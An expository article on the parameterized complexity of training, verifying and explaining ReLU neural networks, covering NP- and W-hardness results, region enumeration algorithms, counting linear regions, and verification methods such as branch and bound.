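# Depth, width and neuron count as parameters in neural network complexity

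## Networks, queries and complexity classes

A neural network is a function built from many copies of a simple unit, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies one fixed function to the total. Work with neural networks involves three recurring computational tasks: training, which means choosing weights that fit given data; verification, which means proving that the outputs stay within allowed bounds; and explanation, which means finding the parts of the input or the network that account for an output. No known algorithm solves every case of any of these tasks in reasonable time, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that none exists.

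Those general results allow networks of any size and shape. A finer question is whether the tasks become easier when the network has few inputs, few layers, narrow layers or few neurons. The question has practical motives. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that practitioners often assume their high-dimensional data lie near a surface of much lower dimension, and that shallow networks are more efficient to train. Parameterized complexity addresses such questions by measuring running time against several numbers instead of one. Researchers rarely applied it to machine learning until recently. According to *Parameterized Analysis in Artificial Intelligence*, a project under Robert Ganian in TU Wien's Algorithms and Complexity Group, most existing tools suit discrete problems on graphs, while many learning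 problems have no straightforward graph form or involve continuous quantities.

### A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons

Most of the theorems concern feedforward networks whose hidden neurons apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a number z into max(0, z). Such a network with ℓ layers takes an input x, a list of d real numbers, and computes

h(0) = x

h(i) = max(0, W(i) · h(i−1) + b(i)), for i = 1, …, ℓ−1

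F(x) = W(ℓ) · h(ℓ−1) + b(ℓ)

Here W(i) is the weight matrix of layer i, b(i) is the layer's list of biases, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The output layer has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative. The first ℓ−1 layers are the hidden layers.

A small example is

F(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 1,

which is another way of writing |x₁ − x₂| − 1. On the input (3, 1) the first hidden neuron gives 2, the second gives 0, and the output is 1. The input dimension d is 2. The number of layers ℓ is also 2, one hidden layer plus the output layer. The width w, the size of the largest hidden layer, is 2, and so is the neuron count k, the total number of hidden neurons. A second hidden layer of two neurons would raise ℓ to 3 and k to 4 and leave w at 2. In general k is at most w(ℓ−1).

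On the input (3, 1), the first neuron is active, meaning its value before the ReLU is positive, and the second is not. The activation pattern records which neurons are active. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network computes a single affine function (here x₁ − x₂ − 1), and nearly every algorithm for ReLU networks uses this fact.

Terminology and notation vary between papers. A "one-hidden-layer" network and a "two-layer" network are usually the same thing. The symbol n can stand for the width in one paper and the number of data points in another.

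### Training, verification and explanation as yes/no questions

Complexity theory usually deals with decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer. A task such as "find the smallest change" becomes a decision problem if we add a number *k* to the input and ask whether a change of size at most *k* exists. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) note in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that lower bounds still apply to the original task, since finding the optimum is hard whenever the yes-or-no version is hard.

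*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) studies the training problem for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Given m labelled data points, a number k of hidden neurons and a target error γ, the problem is to decide whether there are weights and biases for which the total loss is at most γ. The loss is any nonnegative measure of the gap between output and label that is zero only when they agree. These networks have no output bias, so the −1 in the example above is dropped, and the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) now have label 0 while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have label 1. For k = 2 and γ = 0 the answer is yes, since |x₁ − x₂| fits all four points. For k = 1 the answer is no. The output of a single neuron can only rise, or only fall, as its weighted sum grows, so the two points with label 1 would both need larger sums than the two points with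 label 0, or both smaller. This is impossible because the sums at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the sums at (1, 0) and (0, 1). *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (2024) studies the same problem for any directed acyclic graph of neurons, with arbitrary activation and loss functions.

In verification, we are given a network, a polyhedron P of inputs (a set described by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a box) and a polyhedron Q of allowed outputs, and must decide whether every input in P gives an output in Q. The basic case is positivity, the question of whether a one-output network has a value above zero for some input anywhere. If it does, verification fails for the requirement that all outputs stay at or below zero. Positivity holds for the example, with (3, 1) as a witness. The output never exceeds 0 on the box where both inputs lie between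 0 and 1, so the network meets the requirement on that box but not on the whole plane.

An explanation problem takes a network and usually one input. Barceló and colleagues study classifiers on 0/1 features and ask, for example, whether flipping at most a given number of features can change the class, or whether a small set of features determines the class by itself. If the example network assigns class 1 whenever its output is at least 0, class 1 consists of the inputs whose two bits differ. Flipping either bit always changes the class, and neither bit alone determines it. Other explanation problems concern neurons, such as whether a small part of the network is enough to reproduce its behaviour.

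### What NP-hardness establishes

The encoding size N is the number of bits needed to write down the whole instance. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of N. A decision problem is in the class NP if every yes-instance has a certificate, evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

Positivity is in NP, with an activation pattern as the certificate. For a fixed pattern, the network computes an affine function on a polyhedron of inputs, and a linear program (the maximisation of a linear function under linear inequalities) determines whether that function exceeds zero there. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, observes that verification researchers have been reproving this argument for a decade, although it is the simplest case of a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. The argument does not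 give a fast algorithm, because k neurons allow up to 2^k patterns and the right one must first be found. It also requires the weights to be known. If they are unknown, Wurm notes, each neuron multiplies two unknown quantities and the problem can no longer be expressed in linear arithmetic, which is why training can be harder than verification.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, which few researchers believe, an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it in polynomial time. A common choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three literals (variables or negated variables) with "or".

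*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact reduction from 3-SAT to verification. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause gets four hidden neurons. Three of them each contribute 1/3 to the output when their literal is true. The fourth subtracts any surplus, so a clause contributes exactly 1/3 if it has any true literals and 0 if it has none. Fractional inputs cannot raise the maximum, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With c clauses, the maximum output over these inputs is therefore c/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (c−1)/3 if it is not. Any exact verifier that can check whether the output never exceeds (c−1)/3 therefore also solves 3-SAT.

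The resulting network has a single hidden layer, so shallowness alone does not make verification easy. Here d equals the number of variables and k equals 4c, so both grow with the formula. The reduction therefore leaves open how hard verification is when the number of inputs is fixed, say at three, and the number of neurons is not.

### Running time in two numbers

Parameterized complexity attaches a second number, the parameter p, to each instance and tracks its effect on running time separately from that of N. Barceló and colleagues introduce the idea with two classical graph problems. Vertex Cover is the problem of deciding whether some p vertices include at least one endpoint of every edge. Clique is the problem of deciding whether some p vertices are all adjacent to one another. Both are NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and in NP.

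A simple algorithm for Vertex Cover picks an edge that the current selection does not cover. One of the edge's two endpoints has to be in the cover, so the algorithm tries each in turn and continues in each case until p vertices are in use. This creates at most 2^p branches, each with work proportional to the graph's size N, for a total of about 2^p · N steps. The obvious method for Clique is to check all sets of p vertices, of which there are about N^p.

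| | 2^p · N | N^p |
|---|---|---|
| p = 10, N = 1,000 | 1,024,000 | 10^30 |
| p = 10, N = 2,000 | 2,048,000 | about 10^33 |
| p = 11, N = 1,000 | 2,048,000 | 10^33 |

A laptop finishes the million steps in a fraction of a second. The figure of 10^30 overstates the work for Clique, because it counts the same set of vertices in every possible order. Counting each set once leaves about 3 × 10^23 sets, which would still take around eight million years to check at a billion sets per second.

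A problem with input size N and parameter p is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(p) times a polynomial in N whose degree does not depend on p. Vertex Cover, for example, is FPT. The function f can grow arbitrarily fast, so an FPT algorithm can still be useless in practice. The class XP, which is known to be strictly larger than FPT, requires only polynomial time for each fixed value of p, so the degree may grow with p, as it does in N^p. Clique, for example, is in XP.

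Ordinary reductions cannot separate Clique from Vertex Cover. A graph with n vertices has a clique of size p exactly when its complement (the graph with edges and non-edges swapped) has a vertex cover of size n − p. This translation is quick, but it can turn a small parameter into a large one, and an algorithm whose running time grows as 2^(n−p) is slow on large graphs even when p is small. In a parameterized reduction, the new parameter may therefore depend only on the old one, though the reduction itself may take FPT time. Froese and colleagues name this restriction as the main difficulty in their work on verification. Standard NP-hardness proofs have no such limit on the number of inputs, whereas a parameterized reduction from Clique has to produce a network whose input dimension depends only on the size of the clique.

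### Degrees of hardness beyond FPT

To show that a problem is probably not FPT, researchers show that it is hard for a class in the W-hierarchy, which is defined using Boolean circuits. In weighted circuit satisfiability, the input is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and a number p, and the question is whether the circuit outputs true for some input with exactly p ones. A gate is large if it has three or more incoming wires. The weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. The class W[t] contains the problems that have a parameterized reduction to weighted circuit satisfiability for circuits of weft at most t and constant depth.

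Clique fits into weft 1. Give each vertex an input, write a two-wire OR saying "not both" for every pair of non-adjacent vertices, and join all these conditions with one large AND. An input with p ones satisfies the circuit exactly when the corresponding p vertices form a clique. Dominating Set, where every vertex must either be among the p chosen ones or have a neighbour there, needs weft 2: a large OR for each vertex ("this vertex or one of its neighbours") and a large AND over all of them. Without any limit on weft or depth the class is W[P]. Together the classes form a chain,

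FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP,

and most researchers believe that every inclusion is strict. A W[t]-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in W[t]. Clique is W[1]-hard, so a parameterized reduction from Clique to another problem is evidence that the other problem is not FPT either.

A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard already for some constant value of the parameter, which is a stronger hardness result than W[1]-hardness. The textbook example is graph colouring parameterized by the number of colours, which is NP-hard with three colours. A para-NP-hard problem is not in XP unless P = NP, whereas a W[1]-hard problem may still be solvable in polynomial time for each fixed p, with an exponent that grows with p.

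Lower bounds on how fast the exponent must grow rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), because the W-hierarchy does not determine this growth. ETH is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. ETH implies that FPT and W[1] differ, which implies that P and NP differ. ETH also implies that no algorithm solves Clique in time f(p) · N^o(p). Under ETH, an exponent like √p is therefore impossible, and exhaustive search is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

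Instances can have several parameters at once. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) follows the standard practice of adding them, so "FPT in d + k" means that the running time may depend in any way on d and k, as long as neither appears in the exponent of N. Adding parameters never makes a problem harder, so an FPT result still holds when parameters are added, and a hardness result still holds when they are removed. For networks with quantized weights, *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* (Ganian et al., 2026) rules out parameterized tractability for depth and width, but establishes it for width together with the input dimension and either the output dimension or the error bound.

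### Three roles for the same quantity

These theorems treat depth as a constant, a parameter or an index, so similarly worded statements can mean different things. For example, Froese and colleagues solve positivity in time w^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in N.

When ℓ is a constant, every instance has the same number of layers. If ℓ = 3 and d = 2, the bound is w^4 times a polynomial, which is still polynomial. Fixing ℓ alone may do little to make a problem easier, since Barceló and colleagues found that all their hardness results for explanation already hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

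When ℓ is a parameter, it varies from instance to instance, so it matters where ℓ appears in the running time. With d held constant, the exponent (ℓ−1)d still grows with ℓ, so the algorithm runs in XP time but not in FPT time. This growth is probably unavoidable, since Froese and colleagues prove that positivity with parameter ℓ is W[t]-hard for every t, even on networks with one input.

Depth can also determine the index of a complexity class. Froese and colleagues show that positivity for networks with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the input dimension d, for every constant ℓ ≥ 2. Two layers give W[1]-hardness and three give W[2]-hardness. Each added layer moves the hardness result up one level of the W-hierarchy, roughly as another level of large gates moves a circuit up.

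Many apparent contradictions in the literature arise because a quantity, such as the number of neurons, is held constant in one result and allowed to grow with the input in another. Froese and Hertrich prove that training one hidden layer is NP-hard for two-dimensional data. They also cite an algorithm of Arora and colleagues that trains the same kind of network in time 2^k · m^(dk) times a polynomial in N, which is polynomial for two-dimensional data and five neurons. The two results are compatible because the hardness proof lets the number of neurons grow with the instance, while the algorithm is polynomial only when that number is constant.

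### Worst cases and exact answers

Unless a theorem states otherwise, such results concern exact answers in the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no efficient algorithm solves every instance (assuming P ≠ NP), but most instances may still be easy. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses (2026)* studies how hard it is to check whether a point is approximately stationary, with the usual caveat that its lower bounds do not rule out faster algorithms under average-case assumptions, extra geometric regularity or more specialised architectures.

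Soltanalian showed that the hard instances do not rely on exact coincidences among the weights, which any real network would lack. The proof adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of the 3-SAT network. It starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. The distance between the network's maximum and the verification threshold then grows in proportion to the number of clauses c, fast enough to outweigh the accumulated noise, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−c/8). So no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every noisy instance, unless all of NP has efficient randomised algorithms. The result still lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical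 trained networks are hard to verify.

Froese and Hertrich prove that training is hard even when the target error is zero. Their theorems therefore also exclude approximation within any multiplicative factor. An algorithm that guaranteed an error within a factor of ten of the best possible, for example, would have to reach zero error whenever that is achievable, and would thereby solve the exact problem. Froese and Hertrich expect their reductions to extend to additive approximation, for suitable definitions, but leave open what role input dimension and neuron count play there.

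## Enumerating linear regions when inputs and layers are few

A hidden layer of w neurons could in theory have 2^w activation patterns. With few inputs, most of these patterns never occur, and an algorithm can list the ones that do. The standard method for verifying networks of low input dimension is based on this enumeration.

### Cutting the input space with hyperplanes

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive where its weighted sum plus bias equals zero. The inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which is a point for d = 1, a line for d = 2 and a plane for d = 3. A layer of w neurons gives at most w hyperplanes. Together they are called a hyperplane arrangement, and the connected pieces between them are its cells. All inputs in a cell have the same activation pattern, so a network with one hidden layer computes a single affine function there.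 In the earlier example |x₁ − x₂| − 1, both neurons have the line x₁ = x₂ as their hyperplane, so there are only two cells, although two neurons allow four patterns.

Thomas Zaslavsky showed in 1975 that w hyperplanes in d dimensions form at most

R(w, d) = C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, d)

cells, where C(w, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of w. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the other w − 1 hyperplanes cut it into at most R(w−1, d−1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing cell in two, so the maximum is at most R(w−1, d) + R(w−1, d−1). By Pascal's rule, C(w, i) = C(w−1, i) + C(w−1, i−1), this total is exactly R(w, d). Four lines in the plane, for example, form at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 cells. The bound is exact for hyperplanes in general position, which, as Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017),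 in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, put it, basically means that a small perturbation does not change the number of cells.

For fixed d, the sum grows like w^d. The table gives its value for w = 50 and the time needed to solve one linear program per cell, assuming 1,000 programs are solved per second.

| Input dimension d | Maximum number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
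| 1 | 51 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.3 seconds |
| 3 | 20,876 | 21 seconds |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10^10 | 5 months |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 1.1 × 10^15 | 36,000 years |

Trying all 2^50 patterns is impractical even for d = 2, so listing the cells requires a better method. A linear program can test whether a pattern belongs to a cell by looking for a point strictly on the prescribed side of every hyperplane. The incremental method of Rada and Černý, which *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) describes and speeds up, adds one hyperplane at a time and extends only the partial patterns that have passed the test so far. For 50 lines in the plane, this takes at most 41,750 linear programs. Edelsbrunner, O'Rourke and Seidel published a theoretically faster algorithm in 1986. It lists all cells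 in time O(w^d), which is optimal up to a constant factor because the list itself can be that long.

### The ComputeRegions algorithm

In deeper networks, the boundaries are pieces of hyperplanes rather than whole ones. A neuron in the second hidden layer takes a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, which is affine only within each first-layer cell. Its boundary is therefore straight inside each cell and may bend where it crosses into the next.

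Froese and colleagues deal with this in an algorithm called ComputeRegions, which works through the hidden layers in order. For each region found so far, it stores a list of linear inequalities that describe the region, and an affine map that gives the next layer's weighted sums (biases included) in terms of the network's input. At the start there is one region, the whole input space, with no inequalities and the map W(1)x + b(1). At each hidden layer, the algorithm does the following for every stored region:

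1. Set each entry of the affine map to zero, which gives at most w hyperplanes, and list the cells of their arrangement.
2. For each cell, add its inequalities to those of the region: the entry is at least zero for an active neuron and at most zero for an inactive one.
3. Test by linear programming whether the resulting polyhedron is full-dimensional, and discard it if not.
4. For each remaining polyhedron, replace the entries of inactive neurons with zero, multiply by the next layer's weight matrix and add its biases. Store the new map with the longer list of inequalities.

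After the last hidden layer, the stored map is the network's output on that region. Step 3 loses no information about the network's function, because the full-dimensional regions and their boundaries cover the whole input space and the function is continuous.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a small network that can illustrate the steps. It has inputs x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer computes a = max(0, x), b = max(0, y) and c = max(0, −y). The second computes d = max(0, −a + b − c), e = max(0, b) and f = max(0, c), and the output is d − e + f.

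The first pass of ComputeRegions finds the lines x = 0 and y = 0 (the latter twice) and stores the four quadrants. In the second pass, the sum −a + b − c equals y − x on the upper right quadrant, so the diagonal y = x cuts that quadrant in two. The sum is also y − x on the lower right quadrant, but the diagonal does not enter it, and step 3 discards the empty part beyond the diagonal. The two left quadrants stay whole, which leaves five regions in total. The output is −x above the diagonal in the upper right quadrant, 0 on the upper left quadrant, and −y on the other three regions.

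For the running time, suppose that the algorithm has stored at most w^((k−1)d) regions (up to constant factors) before hidden layer k. Each call to the cell-listing routine returns O(w^d) cells, and each cell needs a dimension test and a matrix multiplication, both polynomial in the encoding size N. Layer k therefore takes w^(kd) · poly(N) time and leaves at most about w^(kd) regions. The last hidden layer, k = ℓ−1, dominates the total, which is

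w^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N).

For two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the cell bound is 1,276², or about 1.6 million, regions when d = 2 and about 1.8 × 10^20 when d = 10.

Multiplying the layers' cell bounds in this way overestimates the count for many architectures. If only j neurons of a layer are active on some region, the layer's output there varies in at most j dimensions, so the hyperplanes of later layers cut the region into fewer pieces. Serra and colleagues use this to derive a sharper bound. For two inputs and three hidden layers of two neurons each, the product of the cell bounds is 4³ = 64, while their formula gives 30. They illustrate a network of this shape with 20 regions. Their bound is also more sensitive to narrow layers near the input than near the output. If the first layer has only one neuron, all later boundaries are parallel.

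A tighter bound on the number of regions cannot lower the exponent. When depth and input dimension are constant and all layers have equal width, a 2014 construction by Montúfar and colleagues reaches the w^((ℓ−1)d) bound up to a constant factor. Any faster algorithm would have to avoid visiting every region, and the later sections on verification present evidence that even that cannot reduce the exponent substantially.

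### One linear program per region

Once the regions are known, linear programming can verify that the network maps every input in a polyhedron P to an output in a polyhedron Q. Let v · y ≤ u be one of the inequalities defining Q. On each region C the output F(x) is an affine function of x, so a linear program can maximise v · F(x) over the inputs in both C and P. The network meets the requirement if and only if this maximum does not exceed u for any region or any inequality of Q.

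Froese and colleagues obtain several other problems as special cases. Positivity is the problem of deciding whether the requirement "output at most 0" fails for some input, which takes one linear program per region. The maximum of a network over a polyhedron is the largest of the regional maxima. Testing whether a network computes the zero function uses Q = {0}, which is described by two inequalities and so takes two linear programs per region. In the five-region example, the largest output for x and y between −1 and 1 is 1, reached at y = −1, so positivity holds and the function is not zero.

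All these problems are therefore in XP when parameterized by ℓ and d together. The method is practical only when both numbers are small, because a network with three inputs and twenty layers has an exponent of 57.

### Certificates shorter than an activation pattern

For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues prove the stronger statement that positivity parameterized by d is in W[P]. Their proof uses the fact that a problem is in W[P] if every yes-instance has a certificate of at most f(p) · log N bits that an algorithm can check in FPT time. The usual certificate for positivity, an activation pattern, is too long because it takes w bits.

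The shorter certificate describes a cell through its corners. Some cells are unbounded, so the proof first adds a box of 2d hyperplanes, large enough to meet every cell. Within the box, each cell contains a simplex (a triangle when d = 2) whose d + 1 corners are corners of the cell, and d hyperplanes are enough to determine each corner. Listing them takes on the order of d² · log(w + 2d) bits. The checker computes the corners and averages them to get a point inside the cell. Running the network on that point gives the activation pattern, and one linear program then determines whether the output exceeds zero in the cell. For a million neurons and two inputs, the certificate lists six lines at 20 bits each, or 120 bits in total, instead of a million bits.

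Positivity with one hidden layer is in W[P], but whether it is in W[t] for any finite t is an open question.

A similar argument works for deep networks with a single input, where the parameter is the number of layers ℓ. Every region is an interval. Each new hidden layer either leaves an endpoint of the current interval where it was or moves it to the switching point of one of the layer's neurons. Two choices per hidden layer, one for each endpoint, therefore identify a region. These choices take O(ℓ · log N) bits in total, so positivity with d = 1 is in W[P] for the parameter ℓ.

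A related question, whether every real number occurs as an output, is easy to answer for a single input at any depth. Deleting all biases does not change the answer, and a one-input network without biases is linear on each side of zero, so it is enough to check that the bias-free network's outputs at 1 and −1 have opposite signs.

### Counting regions without using them

Researchers also use the number of regions to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of a linear region in the literature. The five-region example in ComputeRegions has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition.

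| What counts as one region | Number in the example |
|---|---|
| All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| The same, if full-dimensional | 5 |
| A convex piece, in a subdivision with as few pieces as possible | 4 |
| A maximal open connected set with one affine function | 3 |
| A maximal closed, connected, full-dimensional set with one affine function | 3 |
| All inputs with one affine function, connected or not, if full-dimensional | 3 |

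The count of seven includes two half-lines on the x-axis. ComputeRegions lists the regions under the second definition. Counting the distinct affine functions in its output gives the number of regions under the last definition, so both counts are in XP when parameterized by ℓ and d together.

With one hidden layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a network has more than one region, under all six definitions. For the four definitions based on the function alone, this means checking whether the function is affine. The algorithm groups the neurons that share a hyperplane and adds up the changes in slope they cause there. These changes cancel in max(0, z) − max(0, −z), which equals z, but not in |x₁ − x₂| − 1, so the second network has more than one region.

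Counting the linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by a reduction from counting the cells of a hyperplane arrangement, which Nathan Linial had shown to be #P-complete. They orient the hyperplanes so that one point lies on the positive side of all of them, make each hyperplane a neuron, and add the neurons' outputs. Every cell then has its own affine function, so all six definitions give the same count. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can approximate the number of regions within a polynomial factor, and the same question is open for the cells of arrangements.

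With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard under the four function-based definitions. The proof turns a formula with d variables into a network whose first hidden layer computes a function that is positive only close to satisfying 0/1 assignments. A single neuron in the second layer replaces all negative values with zero. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network computes the zero function and has one region. Otherwise it has at least two. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm decides the question in time 2^o(d). Wang proved NP-hardness in 2022, but only for networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input dimension.

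Deciding whether two networks compute the same function shows the same jump in complexity, because their difference is a ReLU network of the same depth. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for one hidden layer but coNP-complete for any constant number of hidden layers that is two or more, which makes it as hard as deciding that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

With three or more hidden layers, even a rough estimate of the number of regions is hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues modify the network so that an unsatisfiable formula still gives one region, while a satisfiable one gives at least 2^d + 1. Distinguishing these cases is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 2^d + 1 unless P = NP. They prove a somewhat weaker bound of the same kind for two hidden layers.

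These are worst-case results, and the paper cites evidence that networks trained by gradient descent have fewer regions, which might allow faster counting. Counting activation patterns is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of neurons k, since an algorithm can try all 2^k patterns. For networks with at least two hidden layers, counting regions under the function-based definitions is W[1]-hard in the input dimension.

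## Bounding the number of neurons

Region enumeration is impractical for a network that takes a 28 × 28 pixel image, because the input dimension d is 784. But if the network has few neurons, an algorithm can try every activation pattern, and the input dimension has little effect on the running time.

### One linear program per activation pattern

Fixing the activation pattern of all k hidden neurons makes the network affine on a polyhedron of inputs, as in the argument that positivity is in NP. The pattern adds k linear inequalities, one per neuron, to those of the input polyhedron P. To check a requirement v · F(x) ≤ t, we solve one linear program with d variables for each pattern, maximising v · F(x) over the inputs in P that fit the pattern. Every input in P fits at least one pattern, so the requirement holds exactly when none of the 2^k maxima exceeds t.

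Running one such check for each inequality on the output takes 2^k · poly(N) time in total, and d affects only the size of each program. Verification is therefore FPT in k. It is also FPT in width and depth together, because k is at most w(ℓ−1). Bounding only width or only depth is not enough, because the 3-SAT reduction needs just one hidden layer and verification is also hard for deep networks of constant width.

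A network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each has 2^20 patterns, or 1,048,576. At 1,000 linear programs per second, trying them all takes about 17 minutes, even with 784 inputs. A network with twenty such layers has 2^200 patterns, about 1.6 × 10^60.

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, verification in time 2^o(k) · poly(N) is impossible, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better in terms of k. This follows because Soltanalian's reduction from 3-SAT turns c clauses into 4c neurons, and the sparsification lemma shows that the hypothesis rules out 2^o(c) algorithms for 3-SAT with c clauses.

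One could first try to lower k by merging neurons that behave alike and proving a bound on the resulting error. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) reports that an earlier method, which clustered similar neurons, kept 80–90% of the network's neurons when it had to give formal error bounds. Even at 80%, a network with 300 neurons would keep 240, leaving 2^240 patterns.

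### Neurons that cannot switch

Verification is often easier than the number k suggests. Wurm notes that if every neuron applies the identity instead of the ReLU, the whole network is affine and each verification question is a single linear program, however many neurons there are. A ReLU network can compute the same function by using two ReLU neurons for each identity neuron, since z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z). This adds neurons without making the function more complicated. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses this replacement to extend an NP-hardness proof to ReLU networks.

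A better parameter is the number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive on the input set P. A neuron is stable if its weighted sum is never negative on P or never positive on P, and unstable otherwise. A stable neuron acts as the identity or as zero throughout P, so only the unstable ones need a case distinction. With u unstable neurons, 2^u linear programs suffice. Shrinking P never raises u and may lower it, which is why the same network can be easy to verify for tiny changes to an image and hard for larger ones.

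Interval bounds can find stable neurons with little computation. The algorithm starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input and computes limits for each neuron's sum. To get the largest possible sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. It then applies the ReLU to both limits of the sum and moves on to the next layer.

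The five-region network from the previous section has six hidden neurons. The first layer contains a = max(0, x), b = max(0, y) and c = max(0, −y), and the second contains d = max(0, −a + b − c), e = max(0, b) and f = max(0, c). On the box 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, the bounds are as follows.

| Neuron | Limits on its weighted sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 to 3 | always active |
| b | −1 to 1 | unstable |
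| c | −1 to 1 | unstable |
| d | −4 to −1 | always inactive |
| e | 0 to 1 | stable |
| f | 0 to 1 | stable |

Here u is 2, so four linear programs replace 64.

Any neuron that interval bounds show to be stable is stable, but the bounds can fail to identify some stable neurons because they don't account for dependencies between neurons. If the second layer also had a neuron with the sum 1.5 − b − c, its interval would run from −0.5 to 1.5. The lower limit requires b = c = 1, but b and c are never both positive, so the true range is 0.5 to 1.5 and the neuron is stable. Interval bounds over a box are exact for the first layer, but in deeper layers, deciding whether a neuron is stable is itself a verification problem.

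In the 3-SAT network, the bounds do not help because all 4c neurons are unstable. On the unit box, three of the four neurons for each clause have sums between −1/2 and 1/2, and the fourth has a sum between −1/3 and 2/3. Noise of standard deviation 0.0005 hardly changes these ranges. Soltanalian explicitly leaves open the possibility of fast algorithms for networks with a bounded number of unstable neurons, and the 2^u method is one such algorithm.

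### Branch and bound

Verifiers rarely solve all 2^u programs. One common approach writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Soltanalian uses this form to check small networks. Stable neurons need only the equation y = z or y = 0. An unstable neuron with limits L < 0 < U gets a binary variable s and four inequalities:

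y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·s, y ≤ z − L(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and s = 0 forces y = 0. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the pairs (z, y) fill a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. This relaxation turns the problem into one linear program, whose maximum is at least the true maximum. If the relaxed maximum is at most t, the requirement holds and the verifier can stop.

Otherwise the verifier branches by picking an unstable neuron and treating the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. The neuron is linear in each case, and the extra inequality can tighten the bounds on other neurons. In the example, splitting b at y = 0 also fixes the sign of c's sum, −y, so two programs suffice instead of four. In both cases, 1.5 − b − c is at least 0.5. Each branch ends when its bound proves the requirement, when its inequalities have no solution, or when the verifier finds a counterexample.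 In the worst case there are still 2^u branches.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares such tools every year on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, mostly avoids general linear programming. It propagates linear upper and lower bounds through the network on a graphics processor, improves them by gradient ascent, and adds the inequalities from each split to the calculation. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck also combines bound propagation with branching. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, splits the input region on smaller problems and ReLU neurons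 on larger networks.

### Activation patterns in trained networks

A network may realize far fewer than 2^k patterns. An algorithm can benefit from this even if it does not know the patterns in advance. If it builds them up one neuron at a time, like the incremental method for hyperplane arrangements, it needs at most 2k linear programs per realized pattern.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number for networks with random weights and biases. If k is at least d, the expected number of activation regions in a sufficiently large cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

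(T·k)^d / d!

The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how concentrated the biases are, but there is no exponent that grows with depth. For a network with one input, this is because a new region begins only where some neuron's sum crosses zero, and the sum of a neuron with moderate slopes and a random bias crosses zero only a few times per unit of length. Many crossings would require either steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights.

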